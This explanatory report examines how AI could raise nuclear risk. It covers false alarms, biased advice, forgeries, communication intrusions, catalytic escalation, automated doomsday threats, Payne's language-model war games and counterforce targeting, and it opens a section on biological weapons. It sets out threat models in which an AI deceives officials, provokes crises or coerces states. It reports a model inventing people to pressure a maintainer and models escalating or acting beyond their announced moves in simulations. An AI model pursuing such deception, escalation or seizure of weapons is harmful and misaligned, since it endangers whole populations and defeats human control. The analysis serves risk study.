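A government could give an AI the authority to order a launch. This could lead to disaster only if the AI made an error, was deceived or pursued an aim of its own. Codes and locks would offer little protection, because the government would already have given the AI the means to issue a valid order. The main safeguard is therefore the government's refusal to delegate that authority.

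Governments say they refuse to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control from seven nuclear-armed states, though their wording varies. Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in full automation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand over the decision, now or later. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, because automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that even the United States needs an automated backup, because leaders have less and less time to decide. Senior US defence officials have rejected the idea.

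The main precedent is Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could retaliate. Historians and analysts disagree about how automatic it was. In the National Security Archive's account, if the system detected certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit orders to the missiles in their silos. An article in War on the Rocks describes a system that automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official. Maas and colleagues write that it would launch the arsenal "(semi)automatically", although it still included a few human operators.

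In all these accounts, people remain part of the system, but the accounts differ on whether those people would make a decision or merely complete a procedure. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people held the launch orders amid so much automation. Only Russian records could settle the disagreement, and the public evidence doesn't even establish how long Perimeter stayed in service.

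Perimeter shows that a nuclear power will automate a great deal if it fears losing its leaders. It is weaker evidence that a state would trust an AI's judgement, because it followed fixed rules. A system like this may even make leaders less hasty, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

### False or distorted warning

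If sensors or computers report an attack that isn't happening, the error leads to a launch only if officers miss it and the leader retaliates before anybody finds it. The main safeguard is checking the report against data from separate sensors, which has worked several times.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a massive Soviet strike. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became US defence secretary, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and the aide called back to say there were 2,200. (According to the National Security Archive, the warning screens showed 1,400.) Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected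 no launches.

By then the military had reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. After six minutes, the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles.

NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also blamed test data accidentally entering the live system, and thought that later changes should prevent a repeat.

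Different faults caused three more false alarms within two weeks in 1980. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the first lasted only six seconds but the second about 30 minutes. Engineers then changed the software to recognise the error, but the change did not identify it immediately when it returned three days later. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, which had put the digit 2 where the missile count should have read zero. Brown expected more false alarms, but Time quotes his promise that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

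The political scientist Scott Sagan has criticised that confidence. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse, American officers might have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous. Journalists at the time asked whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own, and a US defence official could not rule it out.

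In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the supervisor on duty, judged the alarm to be false, and Dumbacher credits his decision with preventing a possible counterattack. Petrov later told interviewers that the system showed only five missiles, whereas he expected a real attack to involve far more. He was using knowledge about war that was not part of the system. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so a different officer would not necessarily have started a war.

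A calculation with made-up numbers shows why separate sensors are valuable. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 100,000. A warning system detects it 99% of the time, but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

| What officials see | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One system gives an alarm | 1% |
| Two independent systems give an alarm on the same day | 91% |
| Two systems give an alarm, but one false alarm in ten affects both | 9% |
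| One system gives an alarm in a crisis, when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 | 91% |

If an AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance in the first row would rise from 1% to about 9%, so officials could take a single alarm more seriously. But if the same AI interpreted the data from both systems and sometimes made the same mistake with each, two alarms would no longer be strong evidence of an attack. The last row supports Sagan's point about bad relations. It also suggests that an AI might make a false alarm more convincing by first leading officials to expect an attack.

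Opinions differ on the use of AI in early warning. Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that it could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater confidence in warnings as a possible benefit. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) accepts that AI improves strategic warning but predicts new vulnerabilities and a greater risk of inadvertent escalation.

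Dumbacher would keep AI out of nuclear early warning altogether. Nobody has launched a nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers would have to train the system on missile tests, records of objects in space and artificial data. This is a strong objection to letting an AI judge whether an attack is under way, but a much weaker one to using it for narrower tasks such as spotting a faulty sensor, for which plenty of real examples exist.

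### Biased advice

An AI adviser could mislead a leader without reporting anything false. It might leave out a reason to wait, rank the options badly or present a guess as near certainty. This would work only if the leader relied on the advice and the staff missed the problem. Other advisers can protect against this if they have their own sources and enough time to disagree.

That protection may be weak in practice. Dumbacher cites research suggesting that people with an average knowledge of AI tend to trust its results instead of checking them, even on matters of national security. Shanahan warns that combining many sources into one clear picture can give leaders false confidence in it. The picture may hide that one source contradicted the others, the kind of disagreement that exposed the false alarm in 1979.

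Rendall and colleagues cite the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to treat opponents as rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. In some war games, AI systems have also been quicker than people to escalate.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that software from the company Rhombus made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them, or 78%, were accurate. If most of the predictions concerned everyday events, that figure is almost no evidence of how well the software would predict a nuclear attack. Even a system that was right 99.9% of the time could be wrong about every attack if attacks were rare enough.

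The same company says that its software once helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though it could have looked like it. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, but software could plausibly prevent a war by finding an innocent explanation for such activity in time.

### Forged messages and images

Crews check the codes on a launch order, so forging one should take more than a convincing imitation of the president's voice. Forged evidence of an attack, such as a fake video of a foreign leader announcing mobilisation, has no codes to check, so officials have to judge it by its source and by whether it fits what else they know.

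Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* that nearly anyone involved in a conflict can now produce realistic fake audio, video and text of the other side's leaders. A few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, another forgery convinced some people that President Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation. Neither forgery is known to have changed a military decision.

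Dumbacher worries that a leader who had seen a forgery might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an attack on an ally. A forgery on its own would probably fail, because radar would show no missiles. It would be far more dangerous if it coincided with a real but ambiguous event. Officials who checked social media and foreign news for confirmation might find the same forgery there and mistake it for independent evidence.

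An AI could try to deceive an analyst or adviser whose report the leader would trust, rather than the leader directly. NTI expects AI, large collections of personal data and computer networks to expose the people responsible for nuclear security to new kinds of attack. Current models can at least try similar deception, as Mythos 5 did when it invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer.

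Forgeries can also make officials doubt what is real. A government that expected fakes might dismiss a genuine message from another government explaining an accident. Direct lines between governments reduce this danger, provided both sides trust them and answer quickly.

### Interference with communications

An outside attack on communications would be more likely to prevent a launch than to cause one, because crews who receive no valid order normally do nothing. But a government that lost contact with its sensors or forces during a crisis might conclude that an enemy was preparing to strike, and strike first for fear of losing everything.

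For this to happen, the AI would have to get into important systems, do enough damage to alarm the government, and mislead it about who was responsible. Backup channels and physical separation make this harder. Keating reports in Vox that many parts of US nuclear command are surprisingly low-tech, partly because officials want to keep vital systems apart from larger networks. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* puts the number of components in the US system at more than 200, so a general statement about isolation cannot describe them all.

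An attacker could also cause alarm without touching the isolated parts of a nuclear command system. Maas and colleagues point out that nuclear command depends on ordinary electricity grids and on computers that supply intelligence. Some military equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on it for a conventional purpose could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Victims often need time to work out who attacked them, so they could mistake an AI's intrusion for an enemy government's. Rendall and colleagues also imagine an intrusion that a government fails to notice, which might lead it to enter a confrontation believing its forces were in better condition than they were.

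The AI break-ins of 2026 were all into civilian systems, so they are weak evidence of how often a model could get into nuclear communications, or of whether anyone would catch it first.

### Provoking a crisis between states

Maas and colleagues use the term catalytic escalation, taken from a classification by the scholar James Johnson, for a nuclear war between two states that a third party sets off. Turchin and Denkenberger had this route in mind for a young AI. The AI might stage an attack that one government blamed on the other, or spread false reports that pushed both towards mobilisation.

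For this route to lead to nuclear use, both governments would have to keep misreading events as the crisis grew and reject every way out before anyone discovered the AI's part in it. They would have more time than after a missile warning, and intelligence services in several countries would be looking for the cause. After the false alarm in 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply irritated Moscow, but the two governments kept talking.

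The AI would also find it hard to predict the result. The Cuban missile crisis brought two nuclear powers close to war but ended in a settlement. An AI that set off a similar crisis might only put both sides on higher alert, with more guards, more suspicion and fewer open networks. Provocation is therefore a poor plan for an AI that needs a particular outcome, though an AI that expected to be switched off within days might still gamble on it.

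Ordinary military competition could make nuclear war more likely without any AI intending it. If one state's autonomous naval drones followed another's nuclear-armed submarines, the first state might see a chance to strike first and destroy them. The other state might fear such an attack even if the drones were only watching. Rendall and colleagues accept that this fear could be unjustified, and they cite James Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures available to a state protecting its forces. But they point out that a frightened government might still fire too soon.

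### Where AI has entered nuclear-related work

By 2026, militaries were using AI much more in work surrounding nuclear forces than in the decision to launch. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense, although work continues on using it in the cyber defence of nuclear command systems. The department is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI to support analysis and planning for its recent operations in Iran.

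Early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who led the command responsible for US nuclear forces, said advanced AI could improve decision-making. He also asked for research on how faults might cascade through the system.

In Schneider's *Nukes and AI*, former US official Chris McGuire calls "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits in detection and early warning, and would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. He recalls that when he suggested this rule at the White House in 2021, defence officials wondered why anyone would want a machine to decide. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision,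 and it repeated the promise in May 2026. "Informing" could cover a good deal of warning and analysis, but the Arms Control Association notes that nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI tools used in this work.

*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* focuses on what the US military calls "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off through means such as cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. AI could help predict a launch and find the targets. The article reports that Rhombus won a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions, and that it has tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. This work is evidence of strong interest in prediction, but it doesn't show that AI has a part in US nuclear decisions.

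A mistaken prediction of an enemy launch could prompt a strike on missiles that nobody was about to fire. After a false alarm about missiles in flight, a leader who waits will learn of the error when none arrive. A false prediction is harder to disprove, because the enemy could still be planning to launch tomorrow.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) that nuclear-armed states are "rapidly integrating AI" into their nuclear operations. This sounds very different from Scharre and Depp's account. Some of the difference may come from what each counts as a nuclear operation, since the same analysis software can be used for both conventional and nuclear planning. Secrecy makes the disagreement hard to resolve, especially for Russia and China, which publish less than the United States.

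### Seizing the weapons or influencing the people

An AI that tried to seize a nuclear weapon would have to get past isolated equipment, codes, locks and crews. It could not practise on the real system without risking discovery, and one failed attempt could lead the government to change its procedures. It could instead try to influence a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. For that, it would need to change what a few people believed, through channels that have to stay open, such as intelligence reports, telephone calls and the news. If it succeeded, the leader would supply the codes and the crews would obey a genuine order.

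This is why Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the New America think tank, told Vox that an AI was not going to kill people with a nuclear weapon anytime soon but might make it more likely that other people would. His comparison is persuasive, although influencing officials may still be very difficult. In each of the false alarms described above, somebody doubted the machine or found that its warning conflicted with other sensor readings. But those alarms were accidents, and nobody was trying to explain away the missing missiles or keep the officers from checking. They are weak evidence of how officials would cope with an AI that was trying to deceive them.

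Maas and colleagues list six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely:

- machines with a part in launch decisions
- less time for human decisions
- failures in supporting systems
- false information
- cyberattacks on nuclear command
- changes in the wider military balance

Their list describes what could happen and gives no probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also raises the possibility that fear of AI's mistakes could make leaders more careful about where they use it. The article describes the evidence as only beginning to emerge.

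Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of nuclear use probably depends on what governments do with any time it saves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants them to use that time to make better-informed decisions. If software cut the assessment of a warning from four minutes to one, the leader could have three more minutes to look for mistakes. But a military might instead plan to respond three minutes sooner, which would leave the leader no more time to check than before.

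A government's own AI could influence a decision about using nuclear weapons through its ordinary work, such as sorting intelligence or drafting options for the leader's advisers. In a crisis, a small bias in that work might be enough to change the decision. Officials might find the bias harder to spot than an intruder, because the reports would come from a system they used every day.

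## What power would nuclear threats give an AI, or a state that relies on one?

Nuclear weapons can give their owner power without exploding, if other governments believe the owner might use them. A threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. An AI might make the threat more believable by launching automatically, so that no leader could back down at the last moment. It might also find and destroy the rival's weapons so that the rival couldn't retaliate. Researchers have used surveys to test how people react to automatic launch, but the claim that an AI could destroy a rival's weapons rests almost entirely on argument.

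### Why a nuclear threat is hard to believe

A threat can aim to deter a government from doing something or to compel it to do something. Compelling is usually harder because, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Delegating Destruction*, everybody can see when a government gives in to a threat meant to compel it, and people tend to be more determined to keep what they have than others are to change it.

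Nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on their owner's homeland, but scholars disagree about whether they can achieve anything more. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that they are useful beyond self-defence. In 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept their presence. Sceptics count this as a failed attempt at nuclear blackmail. Governments do take some nuclear threats seriously, however. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a report that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

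The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a leader can get round the problem by doing things that make war more likely, such as putting forces on high alert, without promising certain war. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

A small risk of nuclear war might be enough to make a target give way. Suppose, for illustration, that the target would lose 5 units by giving way and that each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the target considers only these losses, it should give way once it thinks that refusing carries more than a 0.5% chance of war. But the country making the threat runs the same risk. If it gains 5 units when the target gives way, it benefits from the threat on average only when the target is likely enough to give way.

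| Chance of war if the target refuses | How likely the target must be to give way for the threat to pay off |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 95.2% |
| 100% | More than 99.5% |

The last row describes a threat that its maker will certainly carry out. A human leader would find it very hard to make such a threat, because once the target has refused, the leader would lose 1,000 units by attacking and gain nothing. The target knows this, so it may refuse.

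### Doomsday machines

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, in which a computer was connected to sensors across the United States and to a device that could destroy the world. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set the device off. The threat would be credible because no person would have to decide to carry it out. Kahn opposed building such a machine because a single error would kill everyone and no person could step in to prevent it.

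Schelling's work on commitment explains the attraction of automating nuclear launches. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Governments have milder ways of committing themselves, such as making public threats or letting junior officers launch weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that in all of these cases a person must still choose to launch. A computer could remove that choice, unless somebody had programmed it to take the likely retaliation into account.

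A government that invaded another country could try to deter intervention by setting a computer to launch nuclear weapons automatically at anyone who intervened. The Soviet Perimeter system gave up some human control for a narrower purpose, to guarantee retaliation after an attack.

Handing a nuclear threat to a machine that no one can call off fails if both sides do it. Suppose state A has troops on an island that state B also claims. B's machine will launch if the troops are still there at midnight, and A's machine will launch if they leave. Whatever the troops do, one of the machines launches. Human leaders who had made these threats could still back down at the last minute, but neither government can stop its machine. Each may have switched its machine on because it expected the other to give way. Since the advantage goes to whoever commits first, both have a reason to hurry, and they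 may both commit before either learns what the other has done.

Two machines could also cause a disaster even if their conditions did not contradict each other. One side's machine might launch missiles when it detected enemy strike aircraft taking off, while the other's might send up aircraft when it detected launch preparations. A false alarm on either side could then start a war faster than people could stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems caused a huge fall in share prices within minutes, although the stock market recovered and a nuclear attack could not be undone.

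A government could reduce these dangers by keeping a way to override the machine. But an override restores the leader's option to back down, which made the threat hard to believe in the first place, so the safer the machine is, the less useful it is for coercion. The risk of accidents also has to be extremely small for the threat to be worthwhile. In the example above, a 0.5% chance of accidental war during the crisis would mean an average loss of 5 units, which would cancel the whole gain even if the target were certain to give way.

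### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes people more likely to believe a threat and give in to it. They asked British citizens and members of parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

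In one version of the story, humans would decide whether to launch. In the other, Putin had announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was switched on.

| Who took part | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
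|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Yes | Not by a statistically significant amount |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

The percentages in the middle column are participants' estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. In the 2023 survey, 20% of citizens strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not.

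In an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give the effects as 9 and 13 percentage points. The two figures measure different things in different groups: the 9 points are MPs' greater willingness to back down, and the 13 points are citizens' stronger belief in the threat. The figure of 13 probably comes from the 2024 survey, because the article mentions more than 1,000 citizens and the journal article gives 12.3 for the 2023 survey. (In the 2023 survey, automation also raised the estimated risk of an accidental launch by over 13 points, so the two effects are easy to confuse.)

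Automation made the MPs more willing to back down but, oddly, no more convinced that Russia would attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would make retreat easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are guesses that the experiment did not test.

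The 2023 descriptions stressed that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed those sentences for their 2024 survey of citizens, the effect on belief remained, but the effect on backing down became too uncertain to count as a finding. The public's willingness to give in may therefore depend on how starkly the machine is described.

The experiment has other limits. Each MP read both versions, which helps with a small sample but may have encouraged MPs to treat them differently. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is only about ten people. Few MPs are experts on nuclear weapons, and answering a questionnaire is very different from deciding in a crisis with allies, generals and secret intelligence to consult. Even in the automated version, a large share of the citizens in the 2023 survey supported crossing Putin's line.

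The participants' fear of accidents may help the side making the threat less than Schwartz and Horowitz suggest. They think it could encourage the target to back down, but it might also convince the target that it has to destroy or disable the machine. If the machine might go off by mistake whatever the target does, backing down removes the danger only if somebody then switches the machine off.

### Would anyone believe that the machine exists?

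In the experiment, intelligence agencies had already settled whether a state had really handed its weapons to a computer, the question a real government would struggle with most. In their article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz note that leaders hate to give up control of important decisions, so other governments may doubt a state that claims to have done so. The state could hardly prove its claim by publishing the program, because enemies would search it for weaknesses. And if automated threats work, states have a reason to pretend they have such a machine.

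A false claim might still work, because the target doesn't have to be certain that it is true. In the calculation above, a 0.5% chance of war was enough. The claim might also be more plausible coming from a government that was losing a war or did not trust its own officers. Advances in AI make it more plausible too, although a simple set of rules connected to sensors would commit a leader just as firmly. AI makes the most difference when the machine has to recognise something complicated, such as the start of a NATO intervention, but it is also more likely to make mistakes there.

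An AI acting for itself would first have to convince governments that it controlled a nuclear weapon, which might reveal where it was and how it had got in. Like a human leader, it would also struggle to make its threats credible. If instrumental convergence is right, the AI would want to survive, and a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and data centres it depends on. Governments might therefore expect it to bluff.

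An AI's nuclear threat would be easier to believe if the AI had safe copies elsewhere or expected people to shut it down anyway. An AI that expects to lose everything gives up little by attacking, so a young AI may be more frightening than a secure one. But it would still have to persuade people that giving in would make them safer. If they expected it to make the same threat again next month, they might refuse and risk an attack now.

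Rendall and colleagues mention that very capable AI might let countries make binding commitments, which could help them cooperate as well as coerce one another. A machine that reliably punishes a refusal could in principle also keep a promise not to attack. But the other side would need to check which program was running, and in a nuclear system that may be impossible without exposing military secrets.

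### How AI models behaved in simulated crises

Schwartz and Horowitz studied how people react to an automated threat. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how language models make threats and respond to them. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

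In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. They acted at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

The model that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Moves at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the model had chosen, and its opponent could not distinguish these accidents from deliberate moves.

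| What happened | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least one side made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert | 100% |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 95% |
| At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, mainly against military targets | 95% |
| At least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, such as a threat to destroy cities | 76% |

All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini chose one deliberately, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's smaller escalations into all-out attacks. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes and described them as "strictly limited to military targets".

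The threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe their next move. The rate fell to 18% when the action involved using a nuclear weapon or went further. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest choice was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

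### Why the threats failed, and what the games can predict

The rules of the game explain some of this. A model that stepped down while its opponent kept escalating lost territory. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out attack in the same turn. Otherwise a model could win by launching a nuclear attack, because territory decided the winner regardless of how many people survived. A model therefore lost far less by carrying out a threat than a state would in a real war.

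The instructions also discouraged retreat. According to one scenario, allies would desert a leader who looked weak, and according to another, failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A third, where the regime's survival was at risk, included the line "all options must be considered".

The models' reputations also mattered. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and followed through, so its opponents treated pressing forward as safe. Claude mostly did what it announced at low levels of conflict, but went further than announced in 60% to 70% of its more serious moves. An opponent that believed Claude's threats had no assurance that giving way would stop it. When two copies of Claude played each other, each judged the other credible, and they reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn. Payne calls this a credibility trap. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for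 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals.

Judging the 25% figure requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military moves. A rate of 10% would mean that nuclear threats worked better than the figure suggests, while a rate of 40% would mean that they made de-escalation less likely.

Payne's most useful finding for a government is how much a model's behaviour can change with the situation. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the accompanying stories, which were often more alarming. Either way, officials who tested an AI adviser only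 in calm scenarios could badly misjudge the advice it would give in an emergency.

The games cannot show how likely an AI is to start a nuclear war. The models were playing a part in a fictional contest that they had to win, and nobody would die. There were only 21 games, newer models have since replaced all three players, and no people played under the same rules for comparison. However, Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That makes it less likely that the rules of Payne's games alone explain the aggression, although the models in the 2024 study were even older.

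Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. The models may lack the fear that held leaders back during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, or people may be less restrained than the record since 1945 suggests, because no crisis has yet pushed them far enough. Another possibility is that the models learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. The games cannot show which explanation is right, and each would have different implications for a state that put an AI in charge of its threats.

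### Removing a rival's ability to retaliate

A nuclear threat would be much more credible if the other side could not retaliate. States try to preserve their ability to retaliate by keeping a second-strike force of weapons that would survive a surprise attack, usually on submarines or mobile launchers. Rendall and colleagues list Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among the writers who worry that AI could remove this protection by locating the submarines and launchers, or by creating an impenetrable missile defence. A state that achieved either would have the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

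The attacker would need extraordinary accuracy. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles on separate mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number of missiles that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A missile defence would reduce the risk of retaliation. But even if it stopped 90% of the surviving missiles, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each missile on the ground would still face a 39% chance that at least one nuclear weapon got through. The real risk would also be less predictable than this figure suggests, because the attacker's errors would probably have common causes. If the AI had learned to recognise the wrong kind of truck, for example, dozens of launchers might survive together. The attacker could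 not test the AI against the real force without giving itself away, so its leaders would have to risk their cities on an untested estimate.

James Fearon replies that states could still take countermeasures, such as building decoys or moving their launchers more often. Fearon and Paul Scharre also stress that a good idea still has to go through procurement and production. An AI might design an excellent sensor network in a day, but a state would need years to build it, and its rivals might notice. Rendall and colleagues add that spies could steal the technology and that AI might in some respects make nuclear forces easier to protect.

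Against Fearon's argument, Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who credit a superintelligence with powers traditionally ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people trying to predict whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to rule anything out, but it gives no reason to think any particular method of disarming a rival is more likely to work. Fearon's argument is stronger for an AI only somewhat more capable than people, because such an AI would still depend on sensors, missiles and factories that take years to build.

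An AI acting for itself would gain little from finding a country's launchers unless it also had weapons to destroy them. This ability would therefore mainly benefit a state with large armed forces, or an AI that had already gained control of such forces.

### Why an unfounded fear could still start a war

A government that is afraid of losing its nuclear weapons has to act on what it believes, which may be wrong. Suppose it rates the harm from being struck first at 1,000, because it would lose its weapons and have to surrender, and the harm from striking first at 700. If it rates peace at zero and considers only these harms, it would prefer to strike first once it thought an enemy attack was more than 70% likely. If it trusted its weapons to survive, it might rate the harm from being struck first at only 750, and the threshold would rise to about 93%.

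This calculation holds whether or not the rival's AI can really find the weapons. When one government prepares to fire quickly, its rival can see missiles being made ready and become more afraid of an attack, which gives the first government another reason to worry.

AI makes such fears hard to settle. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles or aircraft, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is stronger. A state could not easily reassure its rival by showing what its AI cannot do, because a new version might be able to do it a few months later.

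A frightened government could spread out its weapons, give more officers the authority to launch them, or automate retaliation, rather than attack at once. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to be especially tempting for states that fear an attack on their leadership, as the Soviet Union did. By seeking an advantage through AI, one state could therefore lead its rival to build something closer to a doomsday machine, which would make a false alarm more dangerous for both.

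A government might also act long before a crisis, to stop a rival from building the AI it feared. States have fought preventive wars when they expected to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues explain why a preventive war over AI might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and the United States and China seem unlikely to bomb each other's data centres over work that looks harmless. But if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, they think the other might risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba.

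The same fear could arise between people and an AI. People might want to shut the AI down before it became too strong, and the AI might expect this and attack first. Rendall and colleagues note that this could happen even if both sides would prefer to cooperate. The danger is much greater if the AI already has access to weapons, because an unarmed AI would have more reason to hide or bargain than to strike.

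## How could biological weapons serve an AI, and how much do current systems help?

An AI trying to obtain a biological weapon, which harms people through disease or toxins, would probably find no stockpile to take over, so it would have to get the weapon made. That requires laboratory work, which an AI cannot do without people or machines. Current models contain a great deal of biological knowledge and help beginners considerably with computer-based tasks. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without it.

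### Why biological weapons appear in the argument

Governments slow the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling fissile material, which is scarce and very hard to make. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) points out that biological threats offer no such control point. Their raw materials occur in nature, and people with modest resources can buy common laboratory equipment. Much of the knowledge is also public, because medical researchers use the same biology to develop vaccines and drugs. This overlap can make it hard for an outsider to tell what a laboratory's staff intend.

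Some diseases also spread by themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that no other weapon of mass destruction can reproduce, so a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster. An AI with little money and no armed forces would therefore not need to produce enough of the weapon to reach every victim.

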